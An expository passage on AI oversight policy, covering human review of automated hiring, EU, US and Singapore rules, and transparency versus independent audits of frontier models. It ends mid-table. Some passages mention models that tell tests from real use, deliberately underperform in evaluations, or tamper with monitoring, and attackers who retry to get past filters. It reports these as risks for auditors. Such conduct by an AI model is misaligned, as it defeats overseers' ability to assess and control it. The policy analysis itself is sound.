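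These rulings make it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a token reviewer or buying the decision in the form of a score. But if a recruiter genuinely reviews a rejection, the decision is no longer solely automated, so the applicant has no right under Article 22 to contest it. The law treats review before the decision as a substitute for appeal afterward, although the two catch different mistakes.

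The Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council, which represents the member states, produced a compromise text that appeared to drop the change, and EDRi welcomed it in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but that negotiations can't begin until the Parliament has settled its own. Article 22 remains unchanged until the negotiations finish.

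### Federal agencies and Singapore

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, sets the rules for American federal agencies. It classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The label applies with or without human oversight, so, unlike under Article 22, adding a reviewer doesn't take a system outside the rules. Agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, train the people who operate them, provide for suitable human oversight and intervention, and, where appropriate, offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Senior officials can waive individual requirements, and the memorandum doesn't bind private employers.

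Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework*, whose second edition appeared in 2020, doesn't assume that every system needs a reviewer. It offers three arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the person does | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Makes the decision, with the AI only recommending | The recruiter approves each rejection |
| Human over the loop | Monitors, and takes over when something unexpected happens | The recruiter watches for odd patterns and can halt the letters |
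| Human out of the loop | Nothing while the system runs | The tool sends the letters itself |

An organisation chooses the level of human oversight by considering how likely and severe the harm is, whether it is reversible, and whether human involvement is practical. A shop's product recommendations can run without human oversight because a bad one does the customer little harm. High-speed trading is too fast for a person to approve each trade. Canada also bases its requirements on the impact of the decision.

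In January 2026 Singapore published a further framework for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using other software. Nobody can approve every step, so the framework advises organisations to set checkpoints where an agent must wait for approval, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions such as making a payment or deleting data. It also warns about automation bias and recommends checking regularly whether the oversight works. This seems a sensible use of reviewers' limited attention, but it depends on foreseeing which steps will matter, and an agent can do a lot of damage through a series of steps that each look harmless.

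### Oversight and control

Laws often use "oversight" for two jobs that Manheim and Homewood (2025) try to separate in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They reserve "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's operation and aim to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for measures that belong to governance or come after the event, and that mostly detect failures, remedy them or create incentives to avoid more. In these terms, a recruiter who must approve each rejection is part of the control of the hiring process. A personnel director who studies last month's overturned rejections and decides whether to keep the hiring tool exercises oversight.

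The boundary depends partly on how one defines the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector, whom a manager can describe as overseeing the line from outside or as one component of a larger system. They advise writing down which description applies and how the arrangement is supposed to achieve its goal.

Oversight prevents harm only if it leads to control. If a personnel director finds that a hiring tool rejects too many older applicants but has no power to change or withdraw it, the finding doesn't protect those applicants. Human control is also limited by how fast people can act and how much they understand. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to supervise, and a person watching an AI system edit a large program often can't tell what the changes will do. In such cases, insisting on a human decision-maker means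 either slowing the system down or pretending that the person is in control.

### What the recruiter would need

The four conditions for effective oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* are a good test of whether a reviewer is pretending. The first three are also the conditions for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a responsible one who also has the right intentions. The Act covers them unevenly:

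| Condition | How the recruiter could lack it | Closest duty in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The override button works, but the letters have already gone out | People must be able to override or stop the system |
| Access to relevant information | The screen shows a score but not the application | People must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output |
| Self-control | The work is so dull that the recruiter's attention drifts | People must be able to stay aware of automation bias |
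| Fitting intentions | The employer pays a bonus for clearing the queue | None directly |

Gaps remain even where the Act has a matching duty. Article 14 mentions understanding the system's output but not its input. A recruiter who can't see the input to a hiring tool can hardly notice that the tool has misread an applicant's degree.

Intentions are the hardest to regulate. A recruiter may have to keep the process fair and invite only the strongest candidates, and these aims conflict when fairness requires interviewing someone with a lower score. Accountability can also backfire. If the recruiter must file a report after overriding the system's recommendation but not after approving it, approving becomes the easier choice.

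### Green's argument that oversight rules do harm

The best-known critique comes from Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Its steps are roughly these:

1. Governments permit algorithms in sensitive decisions on condition that people oversee them. Green surveyed 41 policies, which variously restrict solely automated decisions, insist on human discretion or demand "meaningful" human input.
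2. People can't reliably do what these policies require. They accept bad outputs and override good ones, and neither training nor explanations dependably help.
3. The policies therefore don't protect people from faulty algorithms.
4. But they make those algorithms look safe, so agencies can adopt systems that they would otherwise have to defend on their merits.

Green concludes that oversight requirements legitimise flawed systems and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for them.

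The second step is an empirical claim, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes the research as mixed, with some operators identifying automated errors. The claim is still worth taking seriously for a structural reason. The hiring tool is right 19 times in 20, so a recruiter who checks it usually finds no mistake and has reason to look less carefully. Organisations also tend to buy such tools because they distrust human judgment, and then rely on the same people to correct the tools.

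The fourth step is harder to establish because it depends on what agencies would have done without the requirement, but *State v. Loomis* (2016) fits it well. In that case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that uses a secret method to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. The court allowed this partly because judges would keep their discretion to disregard the scores.

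Green's critique weakens the argument from error reduction most. It also weakens the argument from responsibility, since it is unfair to hold reviewers responsible for errors they had no realistic chance of noticing. It weakens the argument from the right to appeal less, because a reviewer who hears an appeal doesn't have to find the one error among 20 decisions. The applicant points to it and supplies the missing information.

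### Who takes the blame

An ineffective human reviewer may still benefit the company by taking the blame when a system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish made this point in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to a highly automated system absorbs the blame for its failures, despite having had only limited control, and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

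In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety risk assessment, its supervision of its drivers and its failure to deal with the complacency that automation produces. A recruiter who nominally approved 2,000 automated rejections in a week could similarly take the blame after a discrimination claim.

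This reverses the argument from responsibility. Putting a person in the process doesn't guarantee that the right person is responsible, and it may help the employer who set the pace of work avoid the question of their own responsibility.

### Better roles, or proof beforehand

One reply is that most reviewers fail because their jobs are badly designed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies research on work design to the four conditions and recommends interfaces that help overseers master the task and see that their contribution matters. More satisfying work might also make overseers more likely to have good intentions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* makes other proposals that could apply to the hiring case. The recruiter could judge an application before seeing the tool's result, to avoid anchoring on it, or someone without vacancies to fill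 could do the review.

The software can also select which cases need a person. In a method called conformal prediction, it produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set contains only "reject", the decision goes ahead automatically. If it contains both "invite" and "reject", the recruiter decides. On certain tasks, people who chose only from such a set were more accurate. However, nobody reviews the tool's confident mistakes, which may be the ones that affect an unusual group of applicants.

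These changes take time, and many employers buy a hiring tool to save time. Manheim and Homewood accept that a person in the loop can exercise real control, but only if the particular arrangement is deliberately designed and backed by a substantive argument that it works.

Green proposes that a government agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision in question and show evidence that people can carry out the planned oversight. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not adopt the system without democratic approval. For a hiring tool, the evidence might come from a trial in which recruiters review applications with known errors, under the time limits they would face at work.

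Green's proposal keeps human reviewers but requires whoever uses the system to show beforehand that they catch errors. Article 26 requires an employer to appoint a competent person with authority and support, but doesn't require that evidence. Green's approach would be slower and more expensive, and it would block some systems that work well but whose benefits are hard to demonstrate. It is also easier to apply to a public agency than to a private employer, which has no electorate to consult. The employer would have to consult a regulator or the employees' representatives instead, and neither represents applicants who didn't get an interview.

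## The case for transparency first and the case for independent audit first

Green's demand for evidence before an agency adopts an algorithm leaves open who should supply that evidence. Suppose the company behind the hiring tool publishes the tool's 5% error rate. People who put transparency first would begin by requiring such disclosures, because applicants, employers and regulators can't respond to figures they don't have. People who put independent audit first want an outsider to check the figure before anyone relies on it, because the company chose the test, ran it and wrote up the result.

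Lawmakers have mostly debated whether transparency or independent audit should come first for "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones, rather than for hiring tools. Until 2026, American states chose transparency every time.

### Why disclosure might come first

Transparency suits a technology whose risks are uncertain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. A duty to disclose avoids part of this dilemma, because legislators can ask companies which safeguards they use without knowing which ones work. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, defends California's law on these grounds, as a way to generate evidence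 for later policy. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) adds that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A law that makes companies describe their safety tests stays current longer than one that prescribes a particular test, which may be out of date in a year.

Disclosure is also cheap, since a careful developer already has most of the information. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a basic outside audit of a frontier system costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more. The cost is a weak reason to exempt the largest developers from audits, because $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million a year. It matters more for small firms, though auditing a narrow tool needn't cost nearly as much. For example, reassessing a sample of 1,000 applications at three minutes each takes 50 hours.

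A shortage of auditors is harder to solve with money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people specialise in evaluating frontier AI safety from outside the companies. A law that required thorough audits of every developer at once might lead to rushed audits instead.

Finally, other safeguards depend on disclosure. An auditor needs criteria, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders have verified few of the developers' claims, partly because the claims were too vague to verify. Once a company has published the level of danger at which it would hold back a model, an auditor can check whether it kept to that threshold. Even *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which argues for outside audits, calls for public bodies and companies to disclose which algorithms they use, because auditors can't examine a hiring tool they don't know exists. This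 is a good argument for requiring disclosure before audits, but it doesn't show that disclosure reduces risk more than audits do.

### What developers must disclose

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight,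 or a model that evades human control.

With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved, though it doesn't have to use any. The developer must follow its own framework, but it largely decides how demanding that framework is.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. Legislators amended it in 2026 to closely resemble SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers less time than SB 53 does to report serious incidents, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

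The EU's rules on general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. Providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Its signatories send their full safety reports to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most. This lets the AI Office read details that would be dangerous to publish, but outsiders have to trust it to review them carefully.

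| Rules | In force | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | 72 hours | Annual independent audit |
| EU, systemic-risk models | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | External evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |

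### How audits dropped out of the bills and came back

California nearly had an audit duty before it had a transparency law. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire an independent auditor to check their compliance with the law every year from 2026, and to publish a redacted report. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He considered it too broad and not properly based on risk, according to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) by the industry association CCIA. His objections were mainly about which models the bill covered, so the veto isn't evidence that audits themselves were unacceptable.

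Legislators nevertheless became more cautious. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state bills after SB 1047 focused more on transparency and less on liability. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented SB 53 as a "trust, but verify" law. That version required annual independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill. An early draft of the RAISE Act also required audits, but the version the legislature passed did not.

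Illinois reversed the trend in July 2026 with a law that copies most of California's duties and adds an annual independent audit from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain any deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted version of the report.

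This audit checks compliance, mostly with promises the developer wrote for itself. If a company's framework requires it to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, the auditor can find out whether it ran the tests. But a company with a weak framework can still get a clean report, so the audit makes the disclosures more believable without establishing that the models are safe.

More proposals followed in California on 7 December 2026, the first day of the new legislative session. One would place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). In *RTFB*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) supports AB 1, another bill introduced that day, saying it would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place".

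Federal law could override all of these. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years, although nobody has formally introduced it. The draft wouldn't necessarily mean a return to disclosure alone, since the GW Regulatory Studies Center describes it as requiring independent third-party assessment.

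### Whether disclosure is cheap talk

One objection to relying on disclosure is that companies can publish whatever suits them. Raji and colleagues compare AI audits with the certificates that companies obtain for their environmental and social conduct, which risk becoming "cheap talk" because the standards are vague. A developer's safety report could have the same defect. Brundage and colleagues complain that public reports rarely give enough detail to show how a company ran a test, whether the result applies more widely, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

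Defenders of transparency reply that the law prohibits companies from lying. California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bars large developers from misstating whether they follow their own frameworks. The state can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation. The maximum fine in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both states excuse statements made reasonably and in good faith.

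These fines are small for the companies concerned. A developer with $500 million in revenue earns $1 million in less than a day. If it thinks the state has a one in ten chance of discovering a false statement, the expected fine is at most $100,000, which may be less than the cost of delaying a release by a week. The damage to its reputation could be much greater, but only if the false statement is discovered.

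Problems are most likely to come to light through employees. SB 53 prohibits large developers from punishing employees who report catastrophic dangers, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Those companies must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility. California's general labour law partly fills the gap because it already protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of a statute, and a false safety statement is now such a breach. However, an engineer outside the safety team is less secure when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

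Penalties and whistleblowers work well against outright lies, but not against vagueness. A company that promises "appropriate" safeguards has said almost nothing that could prove false, and stricter penalties may even encourage its lawyers to write that way. Selective reporting is in between. If a developer runs ten tests and publishes only the seven with reassuring results, its report may well be legally misleading, but a prosecutor first has to learn about the other three.

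Some information should also stay secret. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone make one, and a full description of a filter shows attackers how to get round it. SB 53 lets developers redact information for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, as long as they describe the redactions where they can. An auditor, unlike the public, can judge whether a redaction is justified. METR, an American evaluation group, once read a developer's unredacted safety document and told the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

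### What outsiders have found

Raji and colleagues argue that a company's own audits have blind spots as well as conflicts of interest. Internal auditors tend to look for problems that worry regulators or customers. A company that sells software to the police, for example, will listen to the police before it listens to the people they stop. Similarly, the maker of a hiring tool hears from employers but seldom from rejected applicants.

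Outsiders have found serious faults that official testing missed. America's standards agency, NIST, tested facial recognition software regularly for years without measuring how accuracy differed between demographic groups. It started measuring this only after an outside audit, *Gender Shades*, drew attention to the problem. NIST then found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

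But using an outside auditor isn't enough. Raji and colleagues describe two audits of companies that sell hiring software. Pymetrics took part in what its auditors called a "cooperative audit", in which the company helped frame the questions. HireVue controlled the scope of its audit and the publicity about it, and required people to sign a confidentiality agreement before reading the report. An employer who knew only that an outside firm had audited the product would not have known about these limits.

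To find out what makes an audit trustworthy, Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit systems outside AI, from children's toys to nursing homes. They looked at:

- how the system chooses whom to audit, and what the audit covers;
- who selects and pays the auditor;
- what the auditor may see;
- what training and standards the auditor must meet;
- what happens after the report.

All the systems gave auditors some access to confidential information. Outsiders who study AI usually lack such access, and some have received legal threats. Facebook, for example, sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivered advertisements. Raji and colleagues conclude that an audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a company auditing itself if the company chooses and pays the auditor, decides the scope and access, and faces few consequences.

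### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues apply similar lessons to frontier AI. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest of the company. An auditor might approve a company's main product while staff use a more dangerous model internally. The company might also connect the approved model to new software a week later, or protect the public product well but store the model where thieves can copy it.

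Since no audit can cover everything, they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence a report deserves:

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor gets | What the auditor may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
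| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to internals, samples of test logs, and interviews with staff | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Full access to models, records and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

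The important difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is that at AAL-2 the auditor stops taking the company's word for most things. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats some of the company's own tests, which can expose sloppy work or selective reporting of flattering results. Unlike these two levels, AAL-4 is designed to catch a determined fraud, and Brundage and colleagues think countries might need it to verify an agreement with a rival.

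They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they knew of only a few assessments that had reached AAL-1, and they considered AAL-4 infeasible for now. Supporters of audit first are therefore asking for something auditors can so far provide only in a weak form. This is a reason to start with modest audits and describe them honestly, since a published AAL-1 report could easily reassure people more than it should.

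### What each degree of access can establish

An auditor with black-box access, the most limited kind, can only send queries and read the answers. This is enough to prove that a fault exists. Without knowing how the hiring tool's software works, an auditor could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age, and a consistent gap in the results would show discrimination.

Queries are much worse at proving that a fault is absent. If an auditor sends *n* randomly chosen queries and sees no failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about

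3 / *n*.

A model that gives 3,000 clean answers in a test could still have a failure rate of one in 1,000. If it answers a million queries a day, it might fail 1,000 times daily. The calculation also assumes that the test queries resemble real ones, whereas an attacker will look for the unusual query that works. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not continue afterwards.

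Somewhat deeper access, often called grey-box, helps with some of these problems. The auditor may see the model's written reasoning, or the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. The auditor can use these probabilities to find that a particular harmful answer has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing, which might otherwise take tens of thousands of queries. The developer can also switch off its filters so the auditor can test whether the model alone can help with a weapon. If it can, the filters are essential and the auditor should try to get past them, but if it can't, it matters much less whether they hold.

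With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's internal parameters and retrain it. Retraining shows whether the developer has removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it, a difference that was important in the case for safe design. It can also help expose a model that deliberately does badly in tests. But researchers don't yet understand models' internals well enough for even complete access to reveal everything a model might do.

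For some questions, the auditor needs evidence from outside the model. To learn whether a developer followed its own rules before a release, the auditor needs records of the decision and interviews with the people who made it. Checking for an undisclosed model requires an account of how the company used its computers. For the hiring tool, the most useful evidence would probably be the applications, the results and the log of the recruiter's decisions. White-box access might show that the tool infers age from graduation dates, which would help the provider fix the problem, but the auditor can establish the discrimination without that access.

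Developers worry that auditors will leak or lose valuable secrets, and a stolen model would be a safety problem too. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or in secure computing environments, where they can run tests that the company can't watch, without copying the model. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such an environment, though only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a version of the bill from May, gave auditors all the material they reasonably needed, including unredacted documents, but let developers restrict note-taking and require auditors to read the material on site.

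### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for future contracts has a reason to be lenient. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, for example, earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron, and approved accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that car owners who can choose their inspector favour lenient ones. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, auditors were more lenient towards factories they had inspected before.

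The Illinois amendment addressed the most obvious conflicts of interest. It prohibited the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it prohibited payment that depended on the audit's result. But the developer still chose and paid the auditor, and the auditing provisions didn't prevent it from hiring a more lenient one the following year.

Raji and colleagues would break this link by having a regulator or accreditation body assign the auditor, or by having a central fund pay. For instance, every large developer might contribute to the fund according to its revenue, and the fund would pay the auditor the regulator assigned. The auditor would then lose nothing by reporting a fault. Evidence from other fields supports the idea, including a randomised trial of environmental audits. However, the regulator would need enough expertise to match auditors with companies,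 and it could come under political or commercial pressure.

Brundage and colleagues also discuss having insurers pay for audits, since insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk. This might work well for ordinary losses, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, but it is less convincing for catastrophes, because an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit while the public's don't. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment model, but they wanted to see progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

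Other rules would help no matter who pays the auditor. One could require companies to change auditors periodically, although the evidence for rotation is mixed because a new auditor needs time to learn how the company works. A ban on auditors selling consultancy to the companies they audit would remove the temptation that Arthur Andersen faced. An oversight board could inspect auditors' work and disqualify those who do it badly, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for American financial auditors.

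The small number of frontier developers makes it unusually difficult for auditors to stay independent. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. Under a 15% limit, an auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven of them as clients, and there may not be enough. Many people with the right expertise also own shares in these companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them.

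### Where European law takes the company's word

The EU's Code of Practice goes further than California or New York. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a systemic-risk model, in addition to testing it themselves. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the full process. It can also do so if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In that case, it must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

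The first exception saves evaluators from repeating work on minor updates. The second is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a company little incentive to offer terms that a good evaluator would accept. Even without the exceptions, the duty is mainly to have the model tested, so it is closer to AAL-1 than to an audit of the whole company. Developers can also decline to sign, but they then have to show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. Brundage and colleagues listed Meta and the Chinese developers among those that hadn't signed.

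The Act relies much more on self-assessment for high-risk systems. Before selling one, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which it carries out itself for most of the listed uses, including hiring. It reviews its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. Authorities can inspect the documents later, but no outsider has to examine a hiring tool before an employer uses it.

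There are exceptions here too. An outside body must assess biometric systems, such as facial recognition, unless the provider has fully applied the relevant European standards. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, generally goes through the assessment for that product, which often involves an outside body. The Act's preamble explains that certifiers have more experience with product safety than with other AI risks, and calls a limited role for outside bodies appropriate "at least in an initial phase".

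Signatories of the Code need outside evaluators for frontier models, where evaluation methods are least settled. Yet the provider of a hiring tool can assess itself, even though an auditor could learn a lot from a random sample of applications. One reason for this slightly odd difference is that a frontier model could do far more harm. Another is that only a few companies train such models, whereas auditors would struggle to examine every high-risk system in Europe.

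Audits don't have to cover every hiring tool. One of the systems that Raji and colleagues compared, the American scheme for telecommunications equipment, checks randomly selected products already on the market. European authorities could likewise select hiring tools at random, assign the auditors and charge the cost to all providers. A provider that published a 5% error rate would then know that an auditor might check the figure.

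## The case for layers without a ranking

A provider that publishes an error rate, knowing that an auditor might check it, is already subject to two safeguards. Many engineers would keep the recruiter as a third safeguard, and wouldn't try to decide which of the three matters most. Their reasoning, which underlies defence in depth, is that every safeguard will sometimes fail, so it matters what else is in place when it does.

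### From reactors to Swiss cheese

The phrase comes from the military, and nuclear engineers adopted it for reactors. Several barriers separate a reactor's radioactive material from the public, including the metal tubes around the fuel, the sealed cooling circuit and the containment building. In 1996 an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency described five levels of protection for these barriers:

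1. Careful design and construction prevent faults.
2. Control systems detect faults and correct them.
3. Safety systems contain the accidents that the designers planned for.
4. Further measures limit the damage from worse accidents.
5. Emergency services protect people nearby if radioactive material escapes.

Nuclear engineers prefer the earlier levels, because preventing an accident is better than cleaning up after one, but they don't accept a weak fourth level just because the first is strong. Defence in depth is therefore compatible with the hierarchy of controls, and anyone who refuses to rank safeguards at all needs a further reason. For AI, the usual reason is that nobody has reliable failure rates for most of the layers.

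The best-known image of the idea comes from the British psychologist James Reason, who compared each safeguard to a slice of Swiss cheese with holes in it. An accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) shows that Reason developed the model in several steps over ten years, directly influenced by the engineer John Wreathall.

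Reason distinguished two sources of holes. Active failures are mistakes by people in direct contact with the system, such as a recruiter approving a wrong rejection. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers or regulators unintentionally created earlier, such as a bonus for clearing the queue. The distinction discourages employers from blaming only the recruiter.

The picture is less helpful for deciding what counts as a slice. Even hospital safety professionals interpreted its slices and holes in quite different ways when researchers surveyed them.

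### How AI developers use layers

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues define defence in depth as independent layers of technical, organisational and societal measures, and illustrate it with a Swiss cheese diagram. They compare it to controlling an infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail sometimes but together reduce infections substantially.

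For a chatbot, the layers might be training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what users type, filtering the model's answers, and monitoring for suspicious accounts. Layers can also lie outside the AI system. A person who gets instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot still needs the materials, and controls on their sale might prevent the attack.

Bengio and colleagues think layering works mainly against accidents, malfunctions and deliberate misuse, and may do less about systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. That seems right, because people can lose their jobs to a system that works as intended, without any single faulty output for a filter to catch.

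Several AI companies refer to defence in depth in their safety frameworks, which commonly use "if-then" commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could help novices build a biological weapon, the company adds specified protections. In the version of its framework that Bengio and colleagues summarise, the Emirati company G42 requires measures such as prompt filtering, real-time monitoring and access controls at its second risk level. At the third, it adds encryption, phased release and a rule that sensitive access needs more than one person.

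The number of layers rises with the danger, but it is hard to tell whether it rises enough. Bengio and colleagues point out that these frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk. Without a limit, a company can call any set of safeguards deep enough. In February 2026, there were also no standardised external audits to check whether companies followed their frameworks.

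### Multiplying the misses

The mathematical case for layers is simple. Let *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ be the shares of errors that three layers miss. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same error is

*m*₁ × *m*₂ × *m*₃.

Suppose each of three layers misses 20% of the hiring tool's 500 errors. If the layers miss errors independently, all three together miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%, or 4 errors. This makes layering attractive when nobody knows how to build a single very good layer. But if all three layers missed the same errors, 100 would remain.

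The returns also diminish quickly. The first layer catches 400 errors, the second 80 and the third 16. Meanwhile, each layer may overturn some of the 9,500 correct decisions. The table assumes that each overturns 1% of those it sees and that no later layer reverses the mistake:

| Number of layers | Original errors left | Correct decisions overturned | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
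| 1 | 100 | 95 | 195 |
| 2 | 20 | 189 | 209 |
| 3 | 4 | 282 | 286 |

By this count, the employer should stop after one layer. It might still want three layers if they can only turn rejections into invitations, because an unnecessary interview does much less harm than a wrongful rejection. For a chatbot, the equivalent error is refusing a harmless question. The multiplication rule ignores such errors, so it makes every extra layer look worthwhile.

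The rule also makes attacks look less likely to succeed than they are, because attackers can try again. If three layers let through 0.8% of attempts, someone who makes ten independent attempts has about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once. After 100 attempts, the chance is 55%. Ten attempts is a realistic test. Bengio and colleagues reproduce results from AI developers in which attackers were allowed ten attempts, and the success rates had been falling but were still relatively high. A monitor that closes an attacker's account after three suspicious requests may be more useful than another filter, because it limits the number of attempts.

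### Audit as a change to someone else's miss rate

The multiplication rule applies to filters, which examine each case and either stop it or let it through. Examples include a recruiter who reads every rejection and a software rule that holds low-confidence rejections for human review.

Publishing an error rate doesn't filter out errors, because it doesn't involve checking any applications. An audit is a very poor filter, since an auditor who samples 1,000 of the 10,000 applications misses at least 90% of the errors on average. It is therefore a mistake to give the audit a miss rate of 20% and multiply that by the miss rates of the other safeguards.

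In a better model, an audit changes the other numbers. Let *N* be the number of errors the tool makes and *m* the share the recruiter misses, so *N* × *m* errors remain. An audit can lower *N* if the provider repairs the tool. It can also lower *m*, though this effect is easier to overlook.

Suppose the recruiter misses 60% of the tool's 500 errors, leaving 300. The auditor reads the logs and finds that the recruiter spends ten seconds on each application. The employer responds by allowing three minutes, and the recruiter's miss rate falls to 40%. Now 200 errors remain. The audit has prevented 100 errors, even if the auditor didn't correct a single rejection. Someone who had counted the audit as another filter with a 20% miss rate would have expected only 60 errors to remain:

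| How the analyst treats the audit | Calculation | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 500 × 0.6 | 300 |
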